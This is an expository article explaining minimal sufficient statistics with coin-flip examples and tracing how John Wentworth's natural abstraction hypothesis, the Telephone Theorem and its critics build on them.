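# Minimal sufficient statistics and the natural abstraction hypothesis

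## What is a minimal sufficient statistic?

A minimal sufficient statistic is the smallest summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the idea to say what a concept is. Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are summaries of the information in one chunk of the world that matters far away from it, and this account leads to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The mathematics is about a century old and can be explained with coin flips.

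### Sufficiency

Suppose someone flips a coin four times, and it lands heads with some probability p. The parameter is p, the unknown quantity of interest, and a statistic is any function of the data. The number of heads, the result of the first flip, and whether any flip landed heads are all statistics. The full sequence, such as HHTT, is also a statistic, since a function may return its input unchanged.

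Ronald Fisher's *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922) described the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", which means replacing more observations than the mind can take in with a few numbers that ideally contain all the relevant information in them. A statistic that achieves this ideal is called sufficient. In Fisher's mathematical definition, a statistic is sufficient if, once its value is known, the distribution of any other statistic computed from the same sample does not depend on the parameter.

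Many reasonable-looking summaries lose some of the relevant information. Fisher's example was the spread of a normal distribution, which many people estimated from the average size of the deviations from the mean. This method needs 14 per cent more observations to be as accurate as one based on the average squared deviation.

If a coin lands heads with probability p, the sequences HHTT and HTHT both have probability p²(1 − p)². The order of the flips therefore doesn't help in estimating p, and the number of heads is sufficient. Given two heads in four flips, each of the six possible sequences has probability 1/6 for every value of p. Someone who knew only the count could roll a die to pick one of the six, and the resulting sequence would be as useful as the real one for any inference about p.

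Whether any flip landed heads is not a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias, because it is the same for HTTT and HHHH, though HHHH is much better evidence that the coin favours heads.

Whether a statistic is minimal sufficient depends on the model and the question. If each coin flip tended to repeat the one before, HHTT (one switch) would be more likely than HTHT (three switches), and the number of heads alone would no longer be sufficient. Fisher knew that statisticians could disagree about what was relevant. In tables of smallpox recoveries, one school treated the proportion of vaccinated patients as relevant and others dismissed it.

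### The factorisation criterion and minimality

Fisher conceded that the definition is not much help in finding a sufficient statistic, since it calls for a comparison with infinitely many others. The factorisation criterion gets around this. A statistic T is sufficient for a parameter θ exactly when the probability of the data x splits into two factors:

P(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x)

Here g depends on the data only through T, and h does not involve θ. The lecture notes *Sufficient Principle, Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (2020) give a short proof for discrete data. P(x | θ) equals the probability of getting the value T(x) times the probability of x given that value. If T is sufficient, the second factor does not depend on θ and can serve as h. Conversely, if P(x | θ) has the factored form, dividing it by the total probability of all data sets with the same value of T cancels the g's and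 leaves an expression without θ, so T is sufficient. For four flips with k heads, g is pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ and h is 1.

Sufficiency on its own is cheap, though. The whole sequence is sufficient, trivially, and so is the pair (number of heads, first flip), because adding something to a sufficient statistic never makes it less sufficient. The pair carries surplus. Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé supplied the missing condition: as Lehmann and Scheffe (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, put it, a sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of all other sufficient statistics. Anyone who holds the pair can read off the count, whereas the count does not determine the first flip, so the pair cannot be minimal. (Minimal means free of surplus, which leaves open how large the summary is.)

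A statistic sorts the possible data sets into groups, one for each value. It is sufficient if all the data sets in a group bear on the parameter in the same way, and minimal sufficient if, in addition, data sets that bear on the parameter in the same way are always in the same group. The likelihood-ratio test for minimality therefore checks that x and y are in the same group exactly when P(x | θ) / P(y | θ) is the same for every θ. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the ratio for two equally long sequences with a and b heads is (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power a − b. This is constant only when a equals b, so the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic.

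Textbooks often state this test without conditions, which is a mistake for continuous data. Cavalcante and Patriota (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, give a counterexample using normal data with unknown mean θ, where the sum of the observations is sufficient. Changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability. So for each θ they set the density to zero at one point, choosing the points so that every possible sample is used for some θ. The distributions stay the same, but no two samples now have proportional densities, so the test wrongly identifies the entire data set as minimal. Their corrected test applies to a statistic already known to be sufficient and compares densities at only countably many values of θ. The problem doesn't arise for coin flips, because each sequence has a definite probability that can't be changed without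 changing the distribution.

### The same idea in bits

We can use information theory to measure the size of these summaries. The entropy of a variable measures uncertainty about it, in bits, and the mutual information between two variables is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the flips (a uniform prior). Each count from 0 to 4 then has probability 1/5, so the count has an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The full sequence has an entropy of about 3.64 bits, and the extra 1.32 bits come from the order of the flips.

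How much of this is information about the coin? Even someone who knew p exactly would still face about 2.89 bits of uncertainty, on average, about how the four flips would fall. The sequence therefore carries 3.64 − 2.89, or about 0.75 bits, about p. The same calculation for the other statistics gives:

| Statistic | Possible values | Entropy (bits) | Information about p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
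| Full sequence | 16 | 3.64 | 0.75 |
| Number of heads and first flip | 8 | 2.85 | 0.75 |
| Number of heads | 5 | 2.32 | 0.75 |
| Was there any head? | 2 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The last column can never rise on the way down from the data to a summary of it. That is the data processing inequality: for any function T of the data X, I(θ; T(X)) ≤ I(θ; X), where I stands for mutual information. The reason is that X already determines T(X), so the information in X splits exactly into two parts,

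I(θ; X) = I(θ; T(X)) + I(θ; X | T(X))

and the last term, the information about θ that remains in the data for someone who already has the summary, cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when θ and X are independent given T(X), which is sufficiency again. In this language a statistic is sufficient when the inequality becomes an equality for every prior on θ, and the minimal one gets there with the least entropy.

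### The posterior as a minimal summary

The summary that works for every problem of this kind is the posterior distribution, the probabilities an observer gives to the possible values of the unknown after seeing the data. Wentworth calls this result the Minimal Map Theorem and proves it first for a yes/no question.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three quarters of the time, with equal prior probability, and let q be the statement that it is biased. After the flips X = HHTT, the posterior P[q | X] is 9/25, or 0.36. By the theorem, this number keeps all the information in X that is relevant to q, and anyone can compute it from any other summary that also keeps all of that information.

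The proof of losslessness starts with the lemma that someone who calculates a posterior of 0.36 and then loses the data should still believe 0.36. This holds because q has probability 0.36 given any data set that leads to that posterior, so it also has probability 0.36 given only that the data set was one of these. The uncertainty about q that remains after seeing the data depends only on the posterior, and by the lemma a person who kept only the posterior has the same uncertainty. Hence I(q; P[q | X]) = I(q; X).

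The posterior P[q | X] is minimal because it is a function of any other summary f(X) that keeps all the information about q. For such a summary, equality in the data processing inequality means that q is independent of X given f(X), so P[q | X, f(X)] = P[q | f(X)]. Since f(X) is computed from X, the left side is just P[q | X], and the posterior therefore depends on X only through f(X).

The same argument works when q has more than two answers. For a general unknown θ, the posterior distribution over θ replaces the single number, and the steps are otherwise the same. With the four flips and a uniform prior on p, the posterior is a curve proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ, so there are five possible curves, one for each count k from 0 to 4.

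The unknown also doesn't have to be a parameter in Fisher's sense. In *Trimming the Independent Fat*, James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2022) define the minimal sufficient statistic of X about Y for any two random variables, by grouping the outcomes of X that give the same distribution over Y. For example, X could be the past of a process and Y its future. They also prove that if X and Y are both replaced by their minimal sufficient statistics about each other, the two statistics still share all the information that X and Y shared.

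### What about the prior?

A commenter on Wentworth's proof pointed out that the posterior is supposed to be a distilled version of the data but also contains the prior, which doesn't come from the data. Averaging the posterior over all data sets, weighted by their probabilities, recovers the prior. The commenter compared choosing a prior to choosing the origin of a coordinate system, which is subjective but in practice unavoidable. Wentworth largely accepted this and replied that the theorem was never meant to get rid of priors.

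That concedes more than it needs to. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | x) = P(θ) · P(x | θ) / P(x)

Two data sets x and y have the same posterior when these expressions are equal for every θ. The prior P(θ) cancels, leaving the condition that P(x | θ) / P(y | θ) equals P(x) / P(y), which does not depend on θ. This is the likelihood-ratio test from before. The prior therefore affects the values of the posterior but not which data sets share one.

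Fisher thought Bayes's uniform prior on a coin's bias p was arbitrary, because a person could just as well measure the bias by an angle φ, with sin φ = 2p − 1, and spread the probability evenly over φ. After x heads and y tails, the uniform prior on p gives a posterior proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ʸ, while the uniform prior on φ reduces each exponent by one half. With three heads and one tail, the average value of p is 0.67 under the first posterior and 0.70 under the second. Two observers who start from these priors therefore disagree about the coin, but both treat HHTT and HTHT as the same evidence and HHHT as different evidence.

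The reply holds only under two conditions. First, the prior must not rule anything out. A person already certain that the coin is fair has the same posterior after every sequence, so all sixteen fall into one group. Second, the unknown must be the parameter itself. Suppose the question is only whether p lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Under a uniform prior, HHHH and TTTT give the same answer by symmetry, but under a prior that leans towards heads they do not. When a question groups many values of p together, the grouping of sequences can depend on the prior, because the observer has to weigh the values of p within each group.

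### Unique up to relabelling

If two statistics are both minimal sufficient, each is a function of the other. For the four flips, the number of heads, the number of tails, the fraction of heads and the posterior curve are all minimal sufficient. So is a code that assigns a different colour to each of the five possible head counts. Lehmann and Scheffe noted that for many purposes only the grouping of outcomes matters, not the function used to label the groups.

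Wentworth makes the same allowance in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. There, a controller must store as little as possible of its early observations while keeping what it needs for a wide enough range of later decisions. It has to store exactly the posterior over the state of the system, but it can encode that posterior in any way. Similarly, if two people each keep the minimal summary of the same four flips, one may write "2" while the other draws a curve that peaks at one half.

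## How does the natural abstraction hypothesis use the idea?

In the coin examples, the statistician chooses the unknown quantity, but in Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the unknown is whatever lies far from the system under study.

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the introduction to a research project, and split it into three claims:

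- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and the third as partly something to prove mathematically. One proposed test of abstractability was to simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate what information one region contains about a distant one, and measure how many dimensions that information has. If all three claims hold, AI systems will reliably learn roughly the concepts people have, and people will be able to specify those concepts precisely. That would make it much easier to build AI that pursues what people care about, since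 people care about things like trees and other people rather than arrangements of particles.

### Distant variables in place of a parameter

A summary is minimal only relative to a question, so anything can look like a good abstraction if someone is free to choose the question. Wentworth raises this problem in *Public Static* (2020). A street map of New York, for example, leaves out potholes and building fronts, but people can still use it to answer questions about routes. If the relevant questions are just the ones a map helps with, every map counts as a good abstraction.

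Wentworth's solution is to ask only about things far away. Two variables are far apart if any influence between them has to go through many others. Noise in those intermediate variables wipes out most of the fine detail. In an example from *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, someone types "4+3" into a computer. The exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit matter only within a few microns, while what reaches the screen depends on the numbers.

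Let X be the detailed state of a system and Y the variables we want X to tell us about. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield define the minimal sufficient statistic of X about Y as the map from each state x to the distribution P(Y | X = x). Wentworth adds a rule for choosing Y, which is to take the variables far away from the system, and the resulting statistic is the abstraction.

| In statistics | In Wentworth's account |
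|---|---|
| Data | Detailed state X of a system |
| Parameter θ | Variables Y far away |
| Sufficient statistic | Any summary that predicts Y as well as X does |
| Minimal sufficient statistic | The abstraction, x ↦ P(Y \| X = x) |

For a gas in a sealed box, X lists the position and velocity of every molecule. Y could be the state of the same gas an hour later, since the distance may be in time. The molecules collide chaotically, so small uncertainties about where they started grow until the observer knows nothing about their individual positions. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box don't change. Starting states with the same three numbers therefore give practically the same predictions, so these numbers are the abstraction. They are also enough to calculate the pressure from the ideal gas law, because the energy and number of molecules determine the temperature.

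This example depends on some uncertainty. If X were exact and the molecules obeyed classical mechanics, x would determine every later collision, and the minimal sufficient statistic would have to keep all the detail. Wentworth relies on nobody having such exact knowledge, and on chaos amplifying even quantum uncertainty.

A gear is a simpler case. It contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number from it, the angle it has turned.

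### Layers around a system

The gas and the gear are simple examples. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) gives a more general result, modeled on the party game in which players whisper a message down a line.

The players correspond to layers of the physical world. A causal model of low-level physics is a graph with a node for every variable and an arrow for every direct influence. A Markov blanket is a cut through this graph that makes the two sides independent once the values crossing the cut are known. A closed box is one example, because while it is shut, the inside can affect the outside only through the walls.

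The blankets can be nested, so that each one encloses all the earlier ones. Around a hot toaster, they could be successive shells of air. M₀ is the state of the toaster, M₁ is the state of the first shell, and so on. Physical influence is local, so any information about the toaster that reaches shell n + 1 must have passed through shell n. The layers therefore form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. For the gas, the layers are snapshots of the molecules at successive times.

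Even starlight crosses every layer of space on its way to the eye. It seems to arrive in a single step only because so little information is lost in each layer. A layer also doesn't have to hold the message in its original form. If the air is always cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount, an observer can correct for the difference without losing any information, but random air currents do destroy information.

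### The Telephone Theorem

The first step of the proof is that information about the start can only fall. The information that two neighbouring layers together carry about M₀ can be split up in two ways:

I(M₀; Mₙ) + I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The second term on the left is zero, because in a Markov chain the next layer has nothing to add about the start for someone who already knows the current one. So

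I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0

The left side is the information lost in one step. It is never negative because of the data processing inequality, which also holds when the steps are noisy.

Second, mutual information cannot be negative. Since it starts finite and never increases along the chain, it must approach a limit. Far enough along the chain, the total remaining loss is therefore tiny.

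Third, suppose that a step loses nothing at all. Then I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) is zero, which means that someone who knows Mₙ₊₁ would learn nothing more about the start from Mₙ. Hence P(M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁). By the Markov property, the same expression also equals P(M₀ | Mₙ). Therefore

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of states that can occur together. The two layers may look quite different, but they agree on one quantity, the posterior over the start. Wentworth calls an equality of this kind a deterministic constraint. Since the posterior is a minimal summary, it holds everything that either layer reveals about M₀, so the constraint carries all the conserved information. The converse is also true. If two layers always agree on some quantity, and that quantity holds all that each of them reveals about the start, then the step has lost nothing. Leon Lang proves both directions line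 by line, for variables with finitely many values, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*.

Real chains usually keep losing a little at every step, so the third step holds only approximately. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, gave the first full formal version. For any Markov chain X₀ → X₁ → … of discrete or absolutely continuous variables, there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that

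1. fₜ(Xₜ) is a sufficient statistic of Xₜ for predicting X₀, and
2. fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞.

Convergence in probability means that, for any fixed margin, the chance that fₜ(Xₜ) differs from f∞ by more than that margin shrinks to zero. The posterior P(X₀ | Xₜ) can serve as fₜ, and it is the minimal choice. In this version, an abstraction is the limit of a sequence of minimal sufficient statistics.

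One commenter on Wentworth's post gave what they called an uncharitable summary of the theorem: it is enough to keep the posterior, which is a tautology, and a chain cannot keep losing information forever. This is a fair description of the mathematics. The commenter thought that Wentworth really wanted to replace the posterior with something recognisable, such as a pressure, a length or an average, but the commenter saw no general way to find such quantities.

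Wentworth's interest was largely practical. Calculating P(Y | X) directly means averaging over every noisy variable in between, which is infeasible for a realistic system. Looking for quantities on which neighbouring layers agree means solving equations, which may be hard but is much more feasible. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth described the result as the main foundation of this work for about a year and a half.

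The same commenter noticed that the theorem runs in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. An abstraction of X should summarise X to predict distant things, whereas the theorem keeps the start fixed as the unknown and summarises ever more distant layers. Mutual information is symmetric, so the amount of information is the same in both directions. But a summary of the air is not a summary of the toaster, so getting from one summary to the other requires a further argument.

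### A two-bit message

In a simple example, a two-bit message is passed along a chain, with all four possible messages equally likely. At each step the first bit is copied perfectly, and the second flips with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit matches its original value with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. Because the flips are symmetric, the results are the same whichever end of the chain is treated as the data.

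| Steps | Chance that the second bit is correct | Information about the original second bit (bits) | Different posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |

The first bit contributes one full bit of information at every distance. The total therefore falls from 2 bits at the start to 1.53 after one step and 1.008 after ten, and settles at 1. Information over long distances is all or nothing in the sense that each bit is either fully preserved or completely lost.

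The last column fits the theory less well. After twenty steps, someone who receives 10 is certain that the first bit was 1 and gives a probability of 0.506 that the second was 0. Someone who receives 11 is equally certain of the first bit but gives a probability of 0.494 that the second was 0. These posteriors differ only slightly, but the minimal sufficient statistic still has to distinguish 10 from 11. At every finite distance, the exact minimal summary is the entire two-bit message, and it shrinks to the copied bit only in the limit.

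An observer who ignored differences of less than two percentage points would treat the two posteriors as the same by step twenty. But the definition of a minimal sufficient statistic includes no such tolerance, so anyone who wants this sensible answer at a finite distance has to add one.

### Copied strings

The first bit survived because every step copied it exactly. Information can also survive when no step copies it exactly, and Wentworth calls this the theorem's big loophole.

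Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They repeat this with each new piece, so after n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings. Each cut has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

The average length in each round holds all the information about the original. Going from one round to the next, the average picks up the mean of 2ⁿ independent errors, and the variance of that mean is σ²/2ⁿ. The variances add up to

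σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

So the average is never worse than a single measurement of the original with error σ, however many rounds go by. If the original length came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3σ, about 1.66 bits of information about it remain indefinitely. With only one copy per round, the errors would add up to a variance of nσ², leaving 0.46 bits after ten rounds and eventually nothing.

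The deterministic constraint here is that the averages in successive rounds are equal, and it holds only in the limit. The averages in rounds nine and ten typically differ by about σ/32, and the probability that any two rounds have exactly equal averages is zero. The formal theorem must therefore be stated in terms of convergence. Wentworth suspected that every constraint of this limiting kind is some sort of average over independent noise, but had no proof.

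The strings also show that having many copies of information protects it in an imperfect world. A gear's rotation speed is protected in the same way. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* points out that anyone who knows this speed can predict the motion of many separate patches of the gear's metal. Wentworth later built a second definition of abstraction on this redundancy.

### Is the infinite limit the right place to look?

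Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the theorem describes what happens at infinite distance, while the abstractions people use belong to finite distances. In their example, the gear's rotation speed, a standard example of an abstraction, matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has washed it out in another galaxy or by the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, the limit therefore discards it.

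A small change to the two-bit message shows how serious this is. If the first bit also flips, but with a probability of only one in a million per step, it still carries 0.99 bits about its original value after a thousand steps. The second bit has by then been useless for hundreds of steps, so any sensible account would call the first bit the abstraction. But after a million steps the first bit carries only 0.013 bits, and in the limit it carries none. The theorem correctly implies that no information survives in the limit, but this doesn't help identify the abstraction at a thousand steps.

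Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was harsher. Soares thought that the theorem has content only in the infinite case, and that this content is not the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. Soares had hoped to learn something about everyday concepts such as windows, of which there are only finitely many.

That is slightly too strong, because the proof does yield a fact about finite chains. A message that starts with 2 bits can lose 0.1 bits or more in at most twenty steps, and in the original two-bit example only three steps lose that much. So most steps in a long chain conserve information almost perfectly. But this isn't enough to identify an abstraction, because the bit that flips once in a million steps never loses more than about 0.00002 bits in a single step and still vanishes in the end. A useful theorem about finite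 chains would have to establish which quantities last over a given range of distances, and how well a summary made of them predicts. Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether there are distinct scales of abstraction, or whether one level gradually becomes the next.

The limit may still be informative. Physicists routinely use the distributions of statistical mechanics, although the universe is not in equilibrium and no real box is perfectly sealed. Soares shared the hope that concepts like "tree" and "window" might be related to an idealised limit in the same way. This remains a hope because the theorem doesn't estimate how far a finite case may differ from the limit.

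Wentworth accepted the objection, agreeing completely with Chan, Lang and Jenner that finite approximations were the right approach. Wentworth explained that the proofs had stayed informal partly because it wasn't yet clear how to handle such approximations, and admitted to Soares having underestimated how hard the extension would be. Wentworth later worked on approximate versions, especially natural latents, a definition of abstraction that can hold approximately among finitely many variables.

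## Does minimal mean low-dimensional?

Minimal does not mean low-dimensional. A minimal summary is no larger than it has to be, but it may have to be as large as the data. Suppose every player in a game of telephone repeats a million-bit message perfectly. Each bit that reaches the last player reveals something about the original message, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole message, however many players there are.

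The Telephone Theorem holds for this chain too, as Chan, Lang and Jenner point out, so it doesn't constrain the size of the summary. Wentworth sometimes cited it as if it did, writing that, by the theorem, distant parts of a large system interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary". Wentworth also called the abstractability claim "basically proven", but admitted in the same passage that the proofs did not yet cover the summary's dimension.

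Wentworth later agreed that this was too strong. Intuitions from physics had led Wentworth to assume that deterministic constraints, the quantities on which distant layers agree, would be few in practice, but the perfect copy has a million, one for each bit.

### Summaries that stay small as data grow

Statisticians worked out in the 1930s when a summary can stay the same size however much data comes in. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, named after the three people who found it independently, applies to samples that are independent and come from the same distribution. It also requires the densities to be smooth and the range of possible values not to depend on the parameter. Under these conditions, a sufficient statistic with a fixed number of dimensions D exists exactly when the distribution belongs to an exponential family:

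P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here f(θ) and g(x) are lists of at most D numbers, and the dot between them means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The data and the parameter interact only through this sum. Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

With n samples, the exponents add up to f(θ) · (g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)). The sum of the g's is therefore sufficient, by the factorisation criterion. An observer can add g(x) for each new observation to D running totals and then discard the observation. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, g(x) is the pair (x, x²), so two running totals are enough for any number of observations.

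The Cauchy distribution looks similar to the normal but has much heavier tails, and it behaves quite differently. Imagine a lighthouse one kilometre off a straight coast, flashing in random directions. The flashes that reach the coast land at positions x with density

P(x | θ) = 1 / (π(1 + (x − θ)²))

where θ is the point on the coast nearest the lighthouse. To find the minimal summary of n flashes, compare two samples x and y using the likelihood ratio. It is constant in θ only if the polynomials (1 + (x₁ − θ)²)···(1 + (xₙ − θ)²) and (1 + (y₁ − θ)²)···(1 + (yₙ − θ)²) are proportional. Proportional polynomials have the same roots, and the roots of the first are x₁ ± i, x₂ ± i and so on, where i is the square root of −1. The two samples must therefore contain the same numbers, perhaps in a different order.

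So the minimal sufficient statistic for the lighthouse is the whole sample, sorted. It discards only the order in which the flashes arrived, so a million flashes still require a million numbers, even though only one number is unknown.

The condition on the range of values excludes cases like the uniform distribution between 0 and θ, where the largest observation is sufficient on its own even though the distribution is not in an exponential family. A commenter noticed that Wentworth's statement of the theorem omitted this condition.

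Wentworth requires the summary to be differentiable because otherwise you could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.314 and 0.271 become 0.321741. The same trick works for a million numbers with infinitely many digits each. Every data set would then have a one-dimensional sufficient statistic, and counting dimensions would be pointless. Requiring differentiability rules out this trick because the packed number jumps as the inputs change.

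### Wentworth's generalisation

The classical theorem is too narrow for a theory of concepts, because the parts of a tree or a gearbox are neither independent nor identically distributed. Wentworth therefore extended it, starting with variables X₁, …, Xₙ that are independent given the unknown Θ but may have different distributions. For example, scientists might estimate the same physical constants with many different experiments.

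If a D-dimensional sufficient statistic exists, the distribution must have the form

P(X | Θ) = exp(f(Θ) · Σᵢ gᵢ(Xᵢ)) · Πᵢ P(Xᵢ | Θ₀) · Πⱼ P(Xⱼ | Θ) / Z(Θ)

where Θ₀ is an arbitrary fixed value of the unknown. The index i runs over ordinary variables, which affect beliefs about Θ only through a shared sum. The index j runs over exceptional variables, which may depend on Θ in any way, and there are at most D of these.

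Suppose a thousand thermometers measure the same temperature with normally distributed errors of the same known variance, and one more measures it with errors that follow a Cauchy distribution. Two numbers are sufficient, the sum of the thousand normal readings and the single Cauchy reading. With a hundred Cauchy thermometers instead of one, the summary would need 101 numbers.

The proof starts from the posterior, which anyone can compute from any sufficient statistic. Wentworth divides the posterior probability of each θ by that of θ₀, takes logarithms and subtracts the prior. What remains is a list with one entry for every θ:

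Σᵢ ln [P(Xᵢ | θ) / P(Xᵢ | θ₀)]

Each variable contributes its own term to this list. Since the list depends on only D numbers, small changes to the data can move it in at most D independent directions.

Now we choose a data set that maximizes the number of available directions, and we pick at most D variables that together produce all of those directions. We hold these variables fixed and vary the rest. The fixed variables still produce the same directions, because their terms don't involve any other variable. The remaining variables can't add a new direction, since that would exceed the maximum. Their contributions therefore lie in a fixed space of at most D dimensions, which gives the exponential form for every variable except possibly the ones held fixed.

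If the variables are also identically distributed, any exception can swap places with an ordinary variable, so there are no exceptions. This version assumes only that the summary has fewer dimensions than there are observations, so it covers finite samples, whereas the classical theorem concerns samples that grow without limit.

The most general version covers networks in which each variable directly affects only a few others. An exceptional variable can now make its neighbours exceptional too. If each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket (its direct causes, its direct effects and their other direct causes), there are fewer than k²D exceptions. Wentworth's example is a circuit of NAND gates, a type of logic gate from which engineers can build any computer. With two inputs and two outputs per gate, k is 6, and the bound is 36D. A ten-number summary of a million gates would allow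 fewer than 360 exceptions. (The theorem is about continuous variables, so the circuit only illustrates how sparse the connections need to be.)

Lang later wrote out a formal proof that also covers networks without arrows, with some regularity conditions still to be clarified.

### Assuming the summary

Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should have roughly exponential-family distributions. But the theorem assumes that a low-dimensional summary exists and derives the form of the distribution from that, so it gives no reason to expect such a summary.

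Soares pressed this point in an exchange with Wentworth. Let Θ be the information that distant parts of the world share, and let G be a summary of what local observations reveal about Θ. Wentworth thought the exponential form would follow as long as Θ was small. Soares replied that the theorem depends mainly on the existence of a small G, and that assuming a small G exists comes close to assuming the conclusion.

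The lighthouse example supports Soares. Its Θ is one number, the position on the coast, but describing G takes as many numbers as there are flashes. Wentworth conceded "a great big gap in the current theorems" and admitted to having repeatedly confused Θ with G. Elsewhere Wentworth had described the theorem more modestly, as narrowing down the possible distributions once some other argument ruled out high-dimensional correlations. Wentworth hoped to find simple, common conditions that would rule out such correlations.

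### The maximum-entropy conjecture

Even a small abstraction might be hard to use if the details it leaves open had a complicated distribution. If a chair consists of a hundred patches of wood with ten possible states each, a full table of probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth conjectured that the distribution of the details, given the abstraction, is usually a maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out distribution with given average values for certain features. Here each feature would be a sum of local terms, as the energy of a gas is a sum over its molecules. Such distributions form exponential families, so a few feature functions would replace the table.

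One of Wentworth's two partial arguments follows the distribution along a telephone chain. Each noisy step mixes distributions together, and mixing cannot reduce entropy, so the entropy should rise until only the conserved quantities limit it. Wentworth called this hand-wavy but checked the result by computer for small systems. The argument also doesn't explain why the features should be sums of local terms, since information in the chain travels in only one direction.

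The other argument uses the generalised theorem. A system starts in some state, and its variables are then repeatedly redrawn at random, one at a time, each given all the others. Only information stored redundantly survives. Wentworth argued that the distribution of the final state given the initial one has the same sparse network structure as the original system. If the surviving information is also low-dimensional, the theorem gives the exponential form, apart from the exceptions.

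The proof of the step about network structure was wrong, as Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner. He put the chance that the whole maximum-entropy statement was false at 80 per cent. In 2023 they wrote that it had become unclear whether the generalised theorem had much to do with abstractions. Even a correct proof would not have shown that the surviving information is low-dimensional, because the argument assumes this.

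### A simulated world

The best direct evidence for small summaries is a simulation in Wentworth's *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021). Wentworth scattered 50,000 points over a plane and joined neighbouring points into triangles. Each point was a variable, equal to a randomly weighted sum of the variables with arrows into it plus independent Gaussian noise. The layout imitates physical space in that most pairs of points are many steps apart.

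Wentworth then chose distant regions and calculated the covariances between their variables. A singular value decomposition splits these covariances into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In a linear Gaussian system, the number of nonzero singular values is the number of dimensions that a summary of one region needs in order to predict the other. The first region had 109 variables and the second had 129. These are the five largest singular values for the first region paired with each of two others:

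| Pattern | Regions 1 and 2 | Regions 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| 2 | 122 | 59 billion |
| 3 | 0.19 | 250 million |
| 4 | 0.001 | 2,239 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 14.6 |

Wentworth did not trust values below about one hundred-millionth of the largest, because rounding errors could produce them. Excluding them leaves three dimensions for each pair. A looser cutoff gives at most seven for the first pair and eight for the second. Other runs usually gave between two and five. The two strongest patterns in region 1 also barely changed when it was paired with a different distant region, with correlations of about 0.996.

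All influence has to cross a region's boundary, so the summary might just be that boundary. Wentworth tested this by enlarging a region step by step. The number of boundary variables grew, but the size of the summary stayed flat.

Wentworth set the random weights at the border between two extremes. With weaker weights, noise destroys all information over long distances, and with stronger ones, a single pattern dominates the whole network. He reasoned that a system that abstracts well at this border should abstract well everywhere. The wiring mattered more than the weights, and in random graphs where any two points are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to about 10 or 12 variables. The method mostly failed when the two regions overlapped or lay very close together.

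The count of three may be too low. For regions 1 and 3, the rounding threshold is about 7,500, so a real pattern with a strength of 1,000 would go undetected. Such a pattern could still be informative, because variables that vary little can have a small covariance and still be strongly correlated. The simulation therefore found a few dominant patterns but did not establish that the others carry no information.

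In his slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth also states that summaries are "empirically" low-dimensional. But the singular values on the slides are the ones from this simulation, so they add no further evidence.

### How much error is acceptable?

As with the two-bit message, the exact minimal summary has to keep every pattern, however faint, so whether the count is small depends on how much information the summary may miss. *Introduction*, the opening post of a recent series on Gaussian natural latents, makes this dependence explicit for two observers whose views share several independent features, each with its own correlation. If the summary may leave a certain amount of the shared information unexplained, the best summary keeps every feature whose correlation is above a threshold determined by that amount and drops the rest.

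For example, suppose three features have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 between the two views. Together they account for 1.55 bits of shared information. The number of dimensions then depends on the allowance as follows:

| Shared information left unexplained (bits) | Dimensions of the best summary |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.09 to 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.67 to 1.55 | 1 |
| 1.55 or more | 0 |

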